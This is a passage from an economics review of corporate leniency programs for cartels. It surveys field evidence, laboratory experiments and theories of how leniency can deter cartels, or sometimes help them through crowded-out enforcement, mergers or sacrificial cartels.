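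The duration of discovered cartels gives better evidence in that case. Suppose half of all cartels are fragile, with a 60 percent chance of surviving each year, and half are stable, with a 90 percent chance. The fragile ones last 2.5 years on average and the stable ones 10, so discovered cartels have an average duration of 6.25 years. If a tougher policy makes the fragile cartels collapse at once, only stable ones are left to discover, and the average rises to 10 years.

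The rise in average duration is temporary because the policy also shortens the lives of the stable cartels. If their chance of surviving a year falls to 85 percent, the average eventually drops to 6.7 years. If it falls to 80 percent, the average drops to 5 years, lower than before the policy. Because average duration can rise or fall in the long run after a leniency program, Harrington and Chang regard a short-run increase as the sign that a policy is working.

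In their numerical analysis, a leniency program led to fewer cartels and a higher rate of discovery with every set of values they tried. But they had not yet included a limit on the number of cases an authority can handle. That limit led to the less favorable result Harrington and Chang reached in 2015.

Harrington and Chang discuss other limits of the duration test. If an industry's profits hardly change from year to year, its cartel does not collapse on its own, and a tougher policy has little effect on how long it lasts before discovery. They also describe a case in which a tougher policy breaks up the longer-lived cartels, though they doubt this is common.

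Researchers see only how long an authority can prove a cartel lasted. Leniency brings in insiders with old notes and diaries, and the EU's partial immunity rule gives them a particular reason to reveal extra years. Recorded cartel durations can therefore rise even if the program has not deterred anyone.

### The European record

*An empirical study of the European corporate leniency program* (Brenner, 2009) examined the 1996 program. Its sample was 61 cartels from 1990 to 2003, according to *The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism*. The study found evidence that the Commission learned more about cartels because of the program, and that investigation and prosecution came to take about a year and a half less.

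Some of that gain may come from the sample. The slowest investigations opened after 1996 were the least likely to have finished by 2003, so a study that ends in 2003 may make the new program look faster than it was. Confessions may also have come mostly in cases that were easy to prove anyway. Still, a company that supplies its own records reduces officials' work, and even a small reduction lets them take on more cases.

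An earlier study of 67 EU cases by Sjoerd (2005), described in the same paper, measured information by the length of the Commission's published decisions. Decisions were longer where a firm had received the maximum leniency. Length is a crude measure, since a complicated cartel takes more words to describe no matter who reveals it.

Brenner also looked for signs that the program had destabilized cartels, using the number and duration of the cartels that the Commission detected, and concluded that his data did not support such an effect. This does not rule out an effect, because the conditions he tested were sufficient but not necessary to show one. A modest effect would also have been hard to detect with 61 cartels spread over 14 years.

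The finding nevertheless fits Stephan's evidence that most cartels reported under the 1996 Notice were failing or had already collapsed. A program that mainly attracts confessions about collapsed cartels can speed up prosecutions without threatening active ones.

Gärtner and Zhou (2012), in *Is There Really a Race to the Enforcer's Door?*, studied 16 years of Commission decisions and found that firms often applied for leniency long after their cartel had collapsed. The delays varied with antitrust policy and the state of the economy. Such late confessions cannot stop an overcharge that has already ended. They can still deter future cartels if firms learn that a partner may expose them years later, though the delays do not prove that firms think this way.

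There is better evidence for the European reform of 2002. *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement* (Zhou, 2016) studied cartels that the Commission prosecuted between 1996 and 2014. It used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to estimate how likely a cartel member was to apply for leniency at each point in time. The 2002 revision raised the rate of applications before an investigation, which supports the Commission's own account of the reform's first year.

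Zhou's other finding fits the theory less well. In the two-firm example, the opening of an investigation makes both firms report. In Zhou's data, the start of a Commission investigation did not change the rate of applications in the market under investigation, but it did raise the rate in other markets where one of the same firms was also colluding. One possible reason is that the Commission often opens an investigation because a member has already confessed, so the immunity is gone before the others know there is a race. Firms in the other markets can still get immunity. For example, Degussa confessed to two more cartels while the Commission was investigating it.

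These European samples include only cartels that the Commission caught. They show how quickly members confessed and how well the Commission then did with its cases, but not how many other cartels kept quiet.

### Profit margins and mergers

Other economists have tried to avoid this problem by studying firms in general. If leniency breaks up or prevents cartels, prices should fall and firms should earn less on each sale, whether or not an authority discovers a cartel. Dong, Massa and Zaldokas (2019) tested this in *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers*, using leniency programs that countries introduced at different times between 1990 and 2012.

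Countries adopted leniency programs at different times, so their firms' gross margins can be compared. Gross margin is the share of sales revenue left after a firm has paid the direct costs of what it sold. Suppose country A adopts leniency in 2000 and country B waits until 2006. If margins fall by 2 percentage points in A between 1999 and 2003, and by half a point in B, the extra 1.5 points may be the effect of the program. A worldwide recession would not explain the difference, because it would affect both countries. Dong and colleagues found that the programs reduced the gross margins of the firms they affected.

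This is some of the best evidence that leniency has helped buyers, but governments choose when to adopt a program. A country that introduces leniency may also be hiring more investigators, raising fines or opening its markets to imports in the same years, any of which could lower margins. The comparison isolates the effect of leniency only if margins in early and late adopters would otherwise have changed in the same way.

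*Busted! Now What?* (Dong, Massa and Žaldokas, 2014), an earlier version of the study, also found that leniency laws led to more cartel convictions. That finding and the large share of cases that authorities now owe to leniency applicants both support the claim about detection across many countries. But convictions can increase for the reasons in the table above, so the margins are better evidence about deterrence.

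Firms also responded by buying their competitors. After a merger, one owner can legally set the prices that a cartel would fix in secret. In the two-firm example, the owners of a merged firm would earn 20 a period without risking a fine or having to trust a partner. The 2014 version reports that affected firms took part in more horizontal acquisitions, meaning purchases of firms in the same line of business, both as buyers and as targets. There was little sign that they formed more strategic alliances.

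*How Effective Were Leniency Programs Globally?*, by Žaldokas, reports that these mergers lowered the stock prices of the firms' corporate customers, apparently because investors expected the customers to face higher costs. Žaldokas and his co-authors concluded that the programs were generally effective, but that the mergers offset part of the benefit and leniency needs strong merger review alongside it. Stock prices reflect investors' expectations, so they are only indirect evidence of what customers later paid.

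Marx and Zhou (2018), in *The Dynamics of Mergers among (Ex)Co-Conspirators in the Shadow of Cartel Enforcement*, found a similar pattern among firms known to have colluded, using 28 years of Commission decisions and records of the firms' mergers. Former partners merged at a much faster pace after their cartel ended, and the leniency program appeared to speed up these mergers. The mergers were concentrated in a few industries and usually involved only a minority of a cartel's members. Leniency may not have caused all of them, since an industry's decline could both end its cartel and lead its firms to merge.

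Firms may also have found legal ways to coordinate without merging. In *Naughty Firms, Noisy Disclosure*, Bourveau, She and Žaldokas (2016) studied how American companies responded when leniency laws abroad made price fixing more costly. The companies began to publish more detail about their customers, contracts and products in their financial reports, which could help rivals align their behavior without meeting. They became vaguer about their competitors, a subject that interests antitrust officials. Some of the collusion that leniency laws ended may therefore have continued in a weaker, lawful form.

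### How stable are cartels without leniency?

Knowing how cartels fare without leniency would help show how much it adds. Finland offers unusual evidence because cartels were legal there for decades. *Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) studies Finnish manufacturing industries from 1951 to 1990.

Even with legal cartels, the researchers often could not tell whether an industry had one in a given year. They used a hidden Markov model, which treats whether an industry has a cartel as a state that changes over time and is only occasionally observed. For example, the records might show a cartel in 1960 and again in 1970 but have no information on the years between. The model estimates how likely cartels are to start and to end, then uses those estimates to calculate the probability that the cartel continued through the gap.

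Hyytinen and colleagues estimated that legal cartels were persistent once formed, and that almost all of the industries they studied had one by the end of the period. This suggests distrust among members does not by itself break up cartels quickly. The estimates are weak evidence about leniency in particular, since any effective prohibition would have changed these firms' behavior. Legal cartels may also last longer because their members don't have to hide their meetings or records.

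The American leniency offer was open to members of the vitamins cartels from 1993. Igami and Sugaya (2022), in *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*, used evidence from American courts and European agencies to calculate whether firms in each vitamin market gained more from continuing to collude than from cheating on the cartel. Collusion had probably stopped being worthwhile in vitamin C by the time that cartel collapsed in 1995, but it stayed worthwhile in vitamins A and E and beta carotene until the prosecution of 1999.

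According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Collusion Course*, new producers had entered the vitamin C market while demand was falling, and the cartel might have survived either problem alone. Someone counting cartels that ended soon after 1993 could easily credit leniency with the vitamin C cartel's collapse, although market conditions are enough to explain it.

Igami and Sugaya mainly studied whether mergers help collusion, so their results bear on leniency only indirectly. A pardon adds little to the gain from cheating when firms think discovery is unlikely, and it was evidently not enough in the three long-lived cartels. They lasted almost six years under the 1993 policy, and Rhône-Poulenc confessed only after prosecutors had begun to investigate the industry. The case is better evidence that leniency helps investigations succeed than that it breaks up profitable cartels that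 no one is investigating.

Calculations of this kind depend on estimates of demand, costs, and how quickly firms would notice one of them cheating. The researchers had unusually good data on vitamins because so many cartel members later confessed. They would not have had such data for a cartel that no one had exposed.

### Whether competition returns

Even when leniency ends a cartel, buyers benefit only if the firms start to compete. Asker (2010), in *Leniency and post-cartel market conduct*, studied parcel tanker shipping, the market that Stolt-Nielsen had divided with Odfjell and Jo Tankers. He found patterns consistent with the cartel's distortions continuing after it broke up.

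Asker suggests that long-term contracts may be the reason. A customer that signed for several years while the cartel was running would stay with its assigned carrier after the cartel ended, at a price set without competing bids. This is consistent with Judge Kauffman's finding that Stolt-Nielsen began to bid for its rivals' customers after March 2002, since a carrier can win only the contracts that come up for renewal. Firms that have spent years learning which customers belong to whom may also leave each other's customers alone without a new agreement.

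Asker calls his evidence preliminary, and it comes from one market. If the pattern is common, the number of cartels broken up through leniency overstates how much buyers have gained. Authorities could require leniency applicants to release customers from contracts signed during the cartel. That would help buyers sooner but make confessing more expensive.

### The fall in applications

Lapenta reported in 2023 that leniency applications in OECD jurisdictions fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2021, with declines in most regions. Firms may be forming fewer cartels, or cartel members may have become less willing to report them, and application counts alone cannot establish which.

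The example gives some reason to doubt that deterrence explains most of the fall. If a program doubles the chance of discovery and halves the number of new cartels from the start, discoveries drop below their old level in the fifth year, and most of the decline is over within ten years. Deterrence from the American and European reforms should therefore have reduced the number of cases well before 2015, unless firms took far longer to adjust than the example assumes. Cases could still have been declining in countries that adopted leniency later.

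Cases that do not begin with a confession could help decide between the two explanations. Lapenta recommends that authorities rely less on leniency and more on whistleblowers and screens, which are statistical searches of prices or bids for signs of collusion. Suppose an authority screens a similar set of public tenders every year. If it finds as many cartels as before while leniency applications fall by half, cartel members have probably stopped confessing. If the screens also find fewer cartels, deterrence becomes a more likely explanation, unless cartels have learned to avoid the patterns the screens look for.

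## What happens when cartels are offered leniency in the laboratory?

Field studies must either examine only the cartels that authorities caught or infer the others from profits and mergers. Laboratory experiments let researchers observe every cartel, including those that the experiment's authority never catches. Volunteers, mostly students, run imaginary firms for real money while a computer records each agreement, price and report. Researchers assign people to different rules at random, so they can be fairly confident that the rules explain any large difference between the groups. They can also test rules that few governments have tried, such as paying a guilty firm to report.

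Most of these experiments follow a similar sequence. In each round, the members of a small group choose whether to talk about prices. If everyone agrees, a discussion window opens and they count as a cartel. Each member then sets a price in private and can ignore the agreement. Members may report the cartel, and the computer convicts some unreported cartels at random. Participants receive their profits, minus any fines, in cash.

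### Groups of three

Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007), in *Blowing the Whistle*, had groups of three sellers play a single round. Buyers bought only from the cheapest seller, so a cartel member undercut by a partner sold nothing. The experiment compared four sets of rules. The first banned talking, and the second fined cartel members 10 percent of revenue with no discount for reporting. The third added leniency to the fines, and the fourth paid reporters a share of the others' fines. Under leniency, fewer groups formed cartels and average prices were lower than under fines alone. More groups formed cartels with rewards than under fines alone, although in theory rewards should have deterred cartels even better than leniency.

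Experiments with a single round may overstate how well leniency works, because cartel members have no chance to punish whoever reports them. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory Evidence on the Effectiveness of Corporate Leniency Programs*, therefore kept the same three people together for at least 20 rounds. They ran 52 groups under four sets of rules. Members chose a price from 101 to 110, the seller with the lowest price took the market, and each unit cost 100 to make. Competition should have driven the price to 101. An unreported cartel had a 15 percent chance of detection each round, and the fine was 10 percent of that round's revenue. Under leniency, the first member to report paid no fine, the second paid half and the third paid all of it.

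Groups formed a cartel in 47 percent of rounds when talking was free of risk, in 27 percent when they risked a fine, and in 13 percent when leniency was also available. The price was above the competitive level in 60, 50 and 16 percent of rounds respectively. Participants under leniency were about as willing to talk as those who faced only fines, but their groups agreed unanimously less often. About one in ten participants never agreed to talk, and one refusal was enough to block a cartel.

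The cartels that did form under leniency made the same promises as the others, and most agreed on the maximum price of 110. But at least one member undercut the agreed price in 97 percent of them, compared with about three quarters of cartels under the other rules. Members reported 78 percent of these cartels, and none lasted more than one round. Only about half of the members who cheated and won the market applied for leniency, although reporting cost one point and the fine could be more than ten. In theory, all of them should have applied.

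### Pairs who could report in secret

In that experiment, members could report only after they had seen the market price. A real firm can undercut its partners and report to the authority before they notice, and Harrington's Deviator Amnesty Effect depends on this. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) added this possibility. Its 390 participants, in Stockholm and Rome, played in pairs and could report secretly before prices became known or openly afterwards.

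Each member of a pair chose a price from 0 to 12. If both charged the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points. If both charged 9, each earned 180. If one undercut the other by charging 7 instead of 9, the undercutter earned 296 and the partner earned 20. After each round, the pair had an 85 percent chance of staying together, which works like a discount factor of 0.85. Where cartels were illegal, an unreported cartel had a 10 percent chance of being detected each round, and each member lost 200 points if convicted.

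| | No enforcement | Fines only | Fines and leniency | Fines and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a cartel in an average round | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Cartels reported by a member in a given round | Not possible | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Average price, all pairs | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Average price inside cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Average price outside cartels | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

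In this experiment, leniency more than halved the number of cartels compared with fines alone, and it lowered the average price. But the surviving cartels charged more, so the average price was almost the same as with no enforcement at all. Counting only cartels would make the program look like a clear success, even though buyers were no better off than with no law.

Cartel prices rose for several reasons. When talking carried no risk, 27 percent of those who started a cartel immediately charged 4 or less, which suggests that they had joined only to cheat. Fines drove some of these people away, leaving cartels whose members were more serious about colluding. But this explains only part of the increase. Among members who charged 5 or more when their cartel began, 34 percent went above 7 without enforcement, compared with 44 percent under leniency and 65 percent under fines alone.

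Under fines alone, members also used the fine against partners who cheated. A member whose partner had cheated reported the cartel openly in 29 percent of cases, although this cost the reporter 200 as well. When Bigoni and colleagues removed the option to report, the average cartel price in the Rome sessions fell from 5.0 to 3.6, so the threat of being reported had been holding cartels together. Participants reported cheats even when they met a new partner every round and could gain nothing from deterring the old one. They apparently wanted to punish cheats even at their own expense. The researchers doubt that this matters much for real firms, for which confessing without leniency would be very costly.

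That punishment was rarely available under leniency, since about 70 percent of cheaters reported in secret as they cheated. Instead, cheaters lost the chance to collude again, because partners seldom formed another cartel after such a betrayal and prices stayed near the competitive level. A member who cheated after at least one round of successful collusion earned an average of 119 points a round afterwards, compared with 160 under fines alone. Members who foresaw this had more reason to stay loyal. The high price of 7.0 is partly a result of how the researchers counted, because a secret report ended the cartel and they did not include the price war that followed. In the first round in which a pair talked, the average price was 6.7 under leniency, 7.0 under fines and 5.9 without enforcement.

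Hinloopen and Soetevent, by contrast, found lower cartel prices under leniency than under the other rules, though the difference was not statistically significant. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because of secret reporting and partly because of how players were matched. A player betrayed early by a permanent partner may never trust that partner again, while one who meets several partners can learn from the first price war and behave more loyally in the next match. Real cartel members rarely change partners, but they may learn from what happened in other cartels, so neither design is obviously more realistic.

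### What rewards added

Under the reward rules, a member who reported alone paid no fine and received the 200 points that the partner paid. Members reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the same round they formed. Only one pair never reported, and they colluded for the remaining seven rounds of their match. The average price was 4.0, close to the competitive price of 3, and this was the only policy under which buyers clearly paid less than with no enforcement.

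With rewards, participants tried to form cartels in 48 percent of opportunities, compared with 38 percent under leniency. They were mostly trying to trap their partners by agreeing on a high price, undercutting it, reporting the partner and collecting the reward. Apesteguia and colleagues had guessed that the same motive explained the cartels in their own reward treatment. But pairs formed cartels that kept prices high for at least a round in 1.7 percent of opportunities with rewards, compared with 5.3 percent under leniency.

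Rewards worked better than the members' expected payoffs would predict. A pair who colluded at a price of 9, and formed the cartel again after every conviction, could expect (180 − 20)/(1 − 0.85), or about 1,067 points each. Cheating at a price of 7, reporting in secret and competing from then on was worth about 863 points under leniency and 1,063 with the reward. Two members who trusted each other completely would therefore still have done slightly better to keep quiet, but almost no one took that chance.

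The design also allowed a fraud like the one that worried Chen and Rey. Two partners could take turns reporting, each collecting as much in rewards as it paid in fines. No pair did this, but unlike real conspirators, they had no way to propose the scheme, because the communication window let them exchange only prices.

### Distrust in place of an authority

In Harrington's theory of private information, firms will not confess unless the authority has some chance of catching them by itself. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011), in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, tested the case where that chance is zero. When the first reporter received leniency, a high fine still strongly deterred cartels. Participants stayed out of cartels mainly because they feared that a partner would undercut and report them. Without leniency, the chance of detection and the expected fine mattered more, and cartel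 members used low fines to punish cheats.

The size of the fine matters even if the authority never opens a case on its own, because a firm's partner may report. A firm that thinks there is a 20 percent chance of this expects to lose 10 if the fine is 50 and 100 if it is 500. Similarly, Chowdhury and Wandschneider (2018) found that leniency was more effective with a high fine and a low chance of detection than with a low fine and a high chance. Hammond listed fear of detection as a condition for a successful program, and in these experiments that fear came mostly from the other members. But strangers at computers may distrust each other more than executives who have met for years do.

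### How quickly people report

*Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier, 2018) studies the race to confess. In its model, two people commit a harmful act together and then decide whether, and when, to report it. The first to report gets the largest discount, and the second may get a smaller one. The act happens once, as in an insider trading scheme, so neither partner has future profits to protect. The model is therefore closest to a cartel that has already collapsed.

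In the experiment, the full fine was 900. An offender who kept quiet had a 40 percent chance of being caught if the partner also kept quiet, and a 90 percent chance if the partner reported. The first to report paid 300 under "strong" leniency or 420 under "mild" leniency, and the second paid the full 900. If both reported in the same second, a coin toss decided the order. The table shows what each person could expect to pay.

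| | The partner stays silent | The partner reports too |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 360 | 810 |
| Report, strong leniency | 300 | 600 |
| Report, mild leniency | 420 | 660 |
| Report, no leniency | 900 | 900 |

Strong leniency creates a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which reporting is cheaper whatever the partner does. In the model, this happens whenever the first reporter pays less than 360, the expected fine for each partner when both stay silent. Under mild leniency, neither gains by reporting if the other stays silent, but silence is better only for someone who is more than 71 percent sure that the partner will stay silent too. If the first reporter pays between 360 and 480, reporting is better for someone who thinks the partner equally likely to report or stay silent, which is the test that Harsanyi and Selten proposed.

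An authority should prefer mild leniency if offenders distrust each other, because it reduces the fine by less and still gets both to confess. Landeo and Spier tested this with 288 students in pairs, who had five practice rounds and then played once for money. Among offenders, 90 percent reported under strong leniency, 76 percent under mild leniency and 6 percent with none. Those who reported took an average of 2.1 seconds under strong leniency and 2.7 under mild leniency, out of the 90 they were allowed. The authority caught nearly all offenders with either kind of leniency, compared with 53 percent without it, and the average fine was highest under mild leniency, at 638.

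The participants' speed is good evidence that they understood the race to confess, but they had practiced it five times, whereas a company's lawyers face it once and must first find out what happened.

Higher expected fines did not discourage the act, although the model predicted that they would. It predicted that 31 percent of pairs would refrain under strong leniency, 54 percent under mild leniency and 8 percent with none. The actual figures were 19, 17 and 27 percent, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Landeo and Spier suggest that participants overestimated their chance of reporting first. Under strong leniency, a participant certain of being first would expect a fine of 300, but the average fine when both report is 600. This explanation remains a conjecture because the researchers did not ask participants what they expected. If it is right, a race to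 confess can produce many confessions and still deter few offenders, because each expects to confess first.

### Ringleaders and open conversation

In one session, Bigoni and colleagues denied immunity to the ringleader, as the United States does. As many cartels formed as before, but prices rose. They warn that two-member cartels are the worst case for such a rule, because only one member can report and there is no race to confess. Clemens and Rau (2019) found that excluding ringleaders also led more participants to become ringleaders. A plausible reason is that taking the lead shows the other firms that the ringleader has nothing to gain by confessing first, which makes it a safer partner.

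Most experiments also restrict what members can say to each other. Hinloopen and Soetevent gave participants a minute to exchange price ranges, partly to stop them from offering outside favors such as buying a beer. Real conspirators can make any promise or threat. Dijkstra and colleagues (2021) and Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2021) let participants communicate freely, and leniency was less effective than it is with restricted messages. Cooper and Kühn had earlier found that free conversation makes collusion more stable, because people can spell out their threats and can punish a betrayal with an angry message, which sacrifices less profit than a price war.

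The restriction is a serious problem for the favorable results because it removes one of the main things that hold real cartels together. Leniency did reduce cartels in the experiment by Apesteguia and colleagues, whose groups could talk for ten minutes. But those groups played only one round, so threats of future punishment carried no weight.

### From the laboratory to real cartels

Leniency worked less well in other experiments. Kim and Noussair found that it exposed more cartels but did not reduce the number that formed, and that extending immunity to more than one firm did not help. Hinloopen and Onderstal (2014) found leniency ineffective in standard auctions, which is discouraging because bid rigging is one of the most common forms of cartel.

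The effect of leniency may depend on place as well as design. Bigoni and colleagues found that in their Rome sessions, 71 percent of participants wanted to talk at the start of a match under fines alone, compared with 22 percent under leniency. In Stockholm the figures were 66 and 53 percent. They suggested that culture may affect which enforcement policy works best, though differences between two groups of students could have many causes.

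Experiments with professionals often give similar results to those with students, according to Fréchette (2015), so a stronger criticism of these studies concerns the size and kind of the penalties. In the Stockholm and Rome sessions, 200 points were worth one euro, so a cartel conviction cost about as much as a cup of coffee. No one risked prison, a lost career or a lawsuit from customers. Fines were also the same whether a cartel lasted one round or twenty, while real fines usually increase with a cartel's duration. Heavier penalties could make people more eager to confess or more careful about whom they collude with, and the experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

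Reporting was also far easier than in practice. One click convicted the other members, and the person reporting didn't have to find documents or persuade a prosecutor. The Stockholm and Rome sessions lasted two hours on average and partners were anonymous, so trust had little chance to develop. No cartel under Hinloopen and Soetevent's leniency rules survived a second round, whereas the vitamins cartel lasted almost six years after the American reform of 1993. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how many real cartels leniency will break up. They are better evidence on how different rules compare, particularly for rewards, which no field study of firms' confessions has yet been able to test.

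## Can leniency end up helping cartels?

A pardon cancels part of the punishment for colluding, so a leniency program could leave some cartels better off. Economists have described several ways this might happen, but most are theoretical, and there is little evidence that real cartels have profited. It is easier to show that confessions take up time officials could spend looking for other cartels.

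### A smaller bill for getting caught

In the two-firm example, when an investigation has a 0.8 chance of succeeding without a confession, a race for immunity cuts each firm's expected payment from 32 to 20. Firms that foresee this have more reason to collude. Suppose the authority investigates in one period out of eight, which keeps the chance of conviction without a confession at 0.1 a period. At a δ of 0.9, the cartel is worth about 32 to each firm if immunity is available only before an investigation, and about 35 if it stays available afterwards. Keeping it available also lets less patient firms collude, since the lowest δ at which the cartel holds falls from 0.78 to 0.71, close to the 0.69 that applied with no leniency.

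Leniency offers made during an investigation matter because most American confessions seem to come during one. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015) interviewed defense lawyers for *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* and put the share at 80 to 90 percent.

The terms of the American program remove much of the danger, because a company cannot get immunity once its conviction is likely. If "likely" means better than even, immunity becomes unavailable at the cut-off that Harrington derived for a cartel of two, and below the cut-off for any larger cartel. The EU has a similar limit. But officials judge the evidence they have when a company applies, so a firm that reports the morning after a raid may get immunity before anyone has read the documents that would have led to its conviction.

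### When confessions crowd out other cases

Leniency can also help cartels by keeping officials busy. In Harrington and Chang's 2015 model, the authority learns of some cartels on its own, pursues a share of them, and wins less often as its caseload grows. It accepts every leniency application and wins all of those cases. Cartels collapse from time to time when cheating becomes too tempting, and their members then race to report them, while members of working cartels keep quiet.

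Suppose there are 100 cartels, of which 20 collapse in a given year. The authority hears of one cartel in five, whether active or collapsed, and wins 60 percent of its cases. After it introduces leniency, all 20 collapsed cartels come forward, and each of their cases takes 80 percent as much work as an ordinary one. The authority still pursues 16 active cartels, but it now wins 40 percent of those cases because its staff are stretched.

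| | Without leniency | With leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, measured in ordinary cases | 20 | 32 |
| Convictions | 12 | 26 |
| Working cartels shut down | 10 | 6 |

Convictions have more than doubled, but officials now shut down fewer of the cartels that are still overcharging buyers. Without the program, the authority would have heard of only a fifth of the collapsed cartels, so its workload grows whenever a leniency case takes more than a fifth of the effort of an ordinary one.

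In Harrington and Chang's model, the total number of cartels rises only if fines are also low. Leniency makes punishment certain for a collapsed cartel, up from a 12 percent chance in this example. That certainty strongly deters new cartels when fines are heavy, but when fines are low it prevents too few to make up for the working cartels that officials no longer catch. If both conditions hold, the number of cartels rises even if the authority chooses its other cases to keep that number as low as possible.

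The result depends on the authority accepting most applications. An authority that could freely ignore applicants would be no worse off with a leniency program. But Harrington and Chang argue that if it turned many away, active cartels would apply in the hope of being refused, since the authority could not then prosecute them.

They think both conditions could plausibly hold in some places. In 2007 the Commission's cartel directorate had about 60 staff and 50 cartel cases. Kai-Uwe Kühn, who served as the Commission's chief economist, said in 2010 that leniency cases seemed to take as long and be as complex as other cases. According to a researcher they consulted, only 13 of the 110 Commission cases with a successful leniency applicant between 1996 and 2012 involved an application made before the cartel ended. Fines were low in Chile, where the maximum was about $25 million per company and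 one suspected cartel was in a chicken market with annual sales of about $1 billion.

None of this measures the number of cartels. Brenner found that European investigations became about a year and a half shorter after 1996, which suggests that leniency cases do save staff time. The result is also less likely to apply in the United States and Europe, where fines are far above the Chilean maximum.

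Even where leniency reduces the total number of cartels, it may protect the most stable ones, which do the most damage. Their members have less reason to fear the race to confess that follows a collapse, so they worry mainly about officials, who now have less time to pursue them. In Harrington and Chang's simulations, a program could therefore shorten the life of the least stable cartels and lengthen that of the most stable. This pattern is hard to detect in the data because researchers see only the cartels that authorities discover, and the least stable ones may no longer form at all.

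Harrington and Chang recommend heavy fines, a quick procedure for leniency cases, and a larger budget for the authority, though governments may be tempted to cut it once firms start coming forward. If leniency cases take little time, leniency can strengthen other enforcement instead of weakening it. Fewer cartels form, so officials have fewer other cases and win more of them, which deters still more cartels. A country that hardly enforced its cartel law before can also safely introduce full immunity, because it has few other cases to crowd out.

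### Turning the offer against partners

A firm may also confess to hurt its competitors. According to Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, Ellis and Wilson showed in 2001 that fines and prison sentences for the other members can give the reporter an advantage once competition resumes. Firms that foresee this may decide not to form the cartel. The advantage may be small, because a fine is a single payment and doesn't change a rival's cost of making the next unit. A fine weakens the rival mainly if it uses up cash the rival needed for investment.

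Ellis and Wilson also found that leniency stabilizes the cartels that do form, and that these are the most harmful ones. Without leniency, a firm that reported a cheating partner would itself be fined 40, so its threat to report is weak. With immunity, the firm pays nothing, so a partner that cheats can expect a fine as well as a price war.

This threat fails if the cheat reports first. Ellis and Wilson treat undercutting partners and reporting them as separate moves, but Spagnolo points out that a firm does best to do both at the same time. Most cheats in the leniency sessions run by Bigoni and colleagues did both at once, so leniency probably weakens the threat in ordinary markets.

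Bid rigging may be an exception. Under the EU and American procurement rules that Spagnolo describes, the buyer cancels a rigged auction and runs it again. Two firms might agree that A will win a contract at an inflated price. If B undercuts A and keeps quiet, A can report with immunity and B is fined 40. If B undercuts A and also reports, B loses the contract. B gains nothing either way, so the agreement can hold even in a one-off auction. But in a market with many small buyers, a firm that cheats keeps the profit on what it has sold. It can also take so little from its partners that they prefer not to report. Hinloopen and Onderstal's finding that leniency was ineffective in standard auctions fits this argument, but it does not show that threats to report were the cause.

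Cartel members could also take turns reporting to share the pardons. With immunity alone, this seldom pays. A report costs the pair 40, or 20 each, while silence costs each firm only 4 in an ordinary period. Reporting is cheaper than silence only if conviction is more likely than not, and then both firms would report without any agreement. Taking turns is a greater danger if the authority pays rewards, the case that worried Chen and Rey.

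### Several cartels at once

Many of the firms that the Commission catches have colluded in more than one product. Marx and colleagues' figures for 2001 to 2012 add up to 74 such firms, counting each vitamin as a separate product, and only 21 of them received full immunity at least once. Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemical company, colluded in nine products and received it in three, while Roche colluded in 13 and BASF in 11 without receiving it in any. There is little sign that firms share immunity among themselves. The elevator makers KONE, Otis, Schindler and ThyssenKrupp each colluded in four products, and KONE received immunity in two, Otis in one and the others in none.

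Marshall (2015) asked in a presentation why large firms that repeatedly collude apply for leniency. He suggested that leniency may work as authorities claim, or that it may catch clumsy cartels that do little harm while giving large firms another tool for enforcing their agreements. Isogai and Shen's *Multiproduct firm's reputation and leniency program in multimarket collusion* describes how such a tool could work. A firm that colludes in many markets, with a different partner in each, reports a partner that cheats. It loses that cartel but gains a reputation for toughness that discourages partners in its other markets from cheating.

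Authorities also make offers that link products. Under the American policy of Amnesty Plus, for example, a firm facing a fine of 40 for one cartel might cut it to 30 by reporting another. This gives firms a reason to expose cartels that officials have not heard of, but it also makes the first cartel safer for a firm that has another to report. If the chance of conviction is 0.1 a period, the firm's expected fine for the first cartel falls from 4 to 3. *What Next* (Marshall, Marx and Mezzetti, 2013) lists Amnesty Plus among the strategies firms can use to reduce their penalties after an authority catches them. The saving is less certain if the same firms belong to both cartels, because they would have to race to report the second one.

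Some firms put different people in charge of each cartel so that an investigation of one does not spread to the rest. *Leniency Programs and Cartel Organization of Multiproduct Firms* (Dargaud and Jacques, 2020) finds that leniency can overcome this precaution, but that it may help collusion in firms that manage their agreements centrally.

Under a companion policy, Penalty Plus, a firm faces heavier penalties if it conceals a second cartel and prosecutors later find it. Prosecutors ask the firms they are prosecuting whether they have colluded in other products. In the model by Marx and colleagues, a firm that falsely says no can never apply for leniency in the second product. They show that cartel members may welcome this restriction, because if both have denied the second cartel, neither has to fear that the other will report it.

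In the two-firm example, suppose the second cartel is worth 20 to each firm and the authority has a one in three chance of investigating it. If an investigation would set off a race to confess, it would cost each firm 20, so the cartel's expected value to each is only about 7. If neither firm can report, an investigation leaves each with an expected gain of 2, and the cartel's expected value rises to 14. The firms could therefore profit from fixing the price of some minor product, letting the authority convict them for it, and denying everything else. If the minor cartel costs them 2 each in fines, each gains about 5. Marx and colleagues call such a decoy a sacrificial cartel.

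The scheme stops being profitable if a conviction draws enough attention to the firms' other products. In this example, that happens once the chance of an investigation in the second product rises from 33 to about 63 percent. Marx and colleagues also acknowledge that a large enough extra fine for lying would make firms confess, though legal limits may rule out such a fine. Managers who lie may also face charges of perjury or obstruction of justice. The sacrificial cartel remains a theoretical possibility, and Marx and colleagues do not give an actual case of one.

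The evidence on linked products mostly favors the authorities. In both Zhou's European data and the American record, investigating one cartel helped expose others. But this evidence can't include any second cartel that firms managed to conceal.

### Firms that collude again

If leniency made punishment too light, firms already caught would probably collude again. The measured rate of repeat offending depends heavily on how it is defined. The economist Catarina Marvão examined 510 cartel members that the Commission fined between 1998 and 2014. FREE Policy Brief's *The Issue of Repeat Cartel Offences* reports her results under three definitions.

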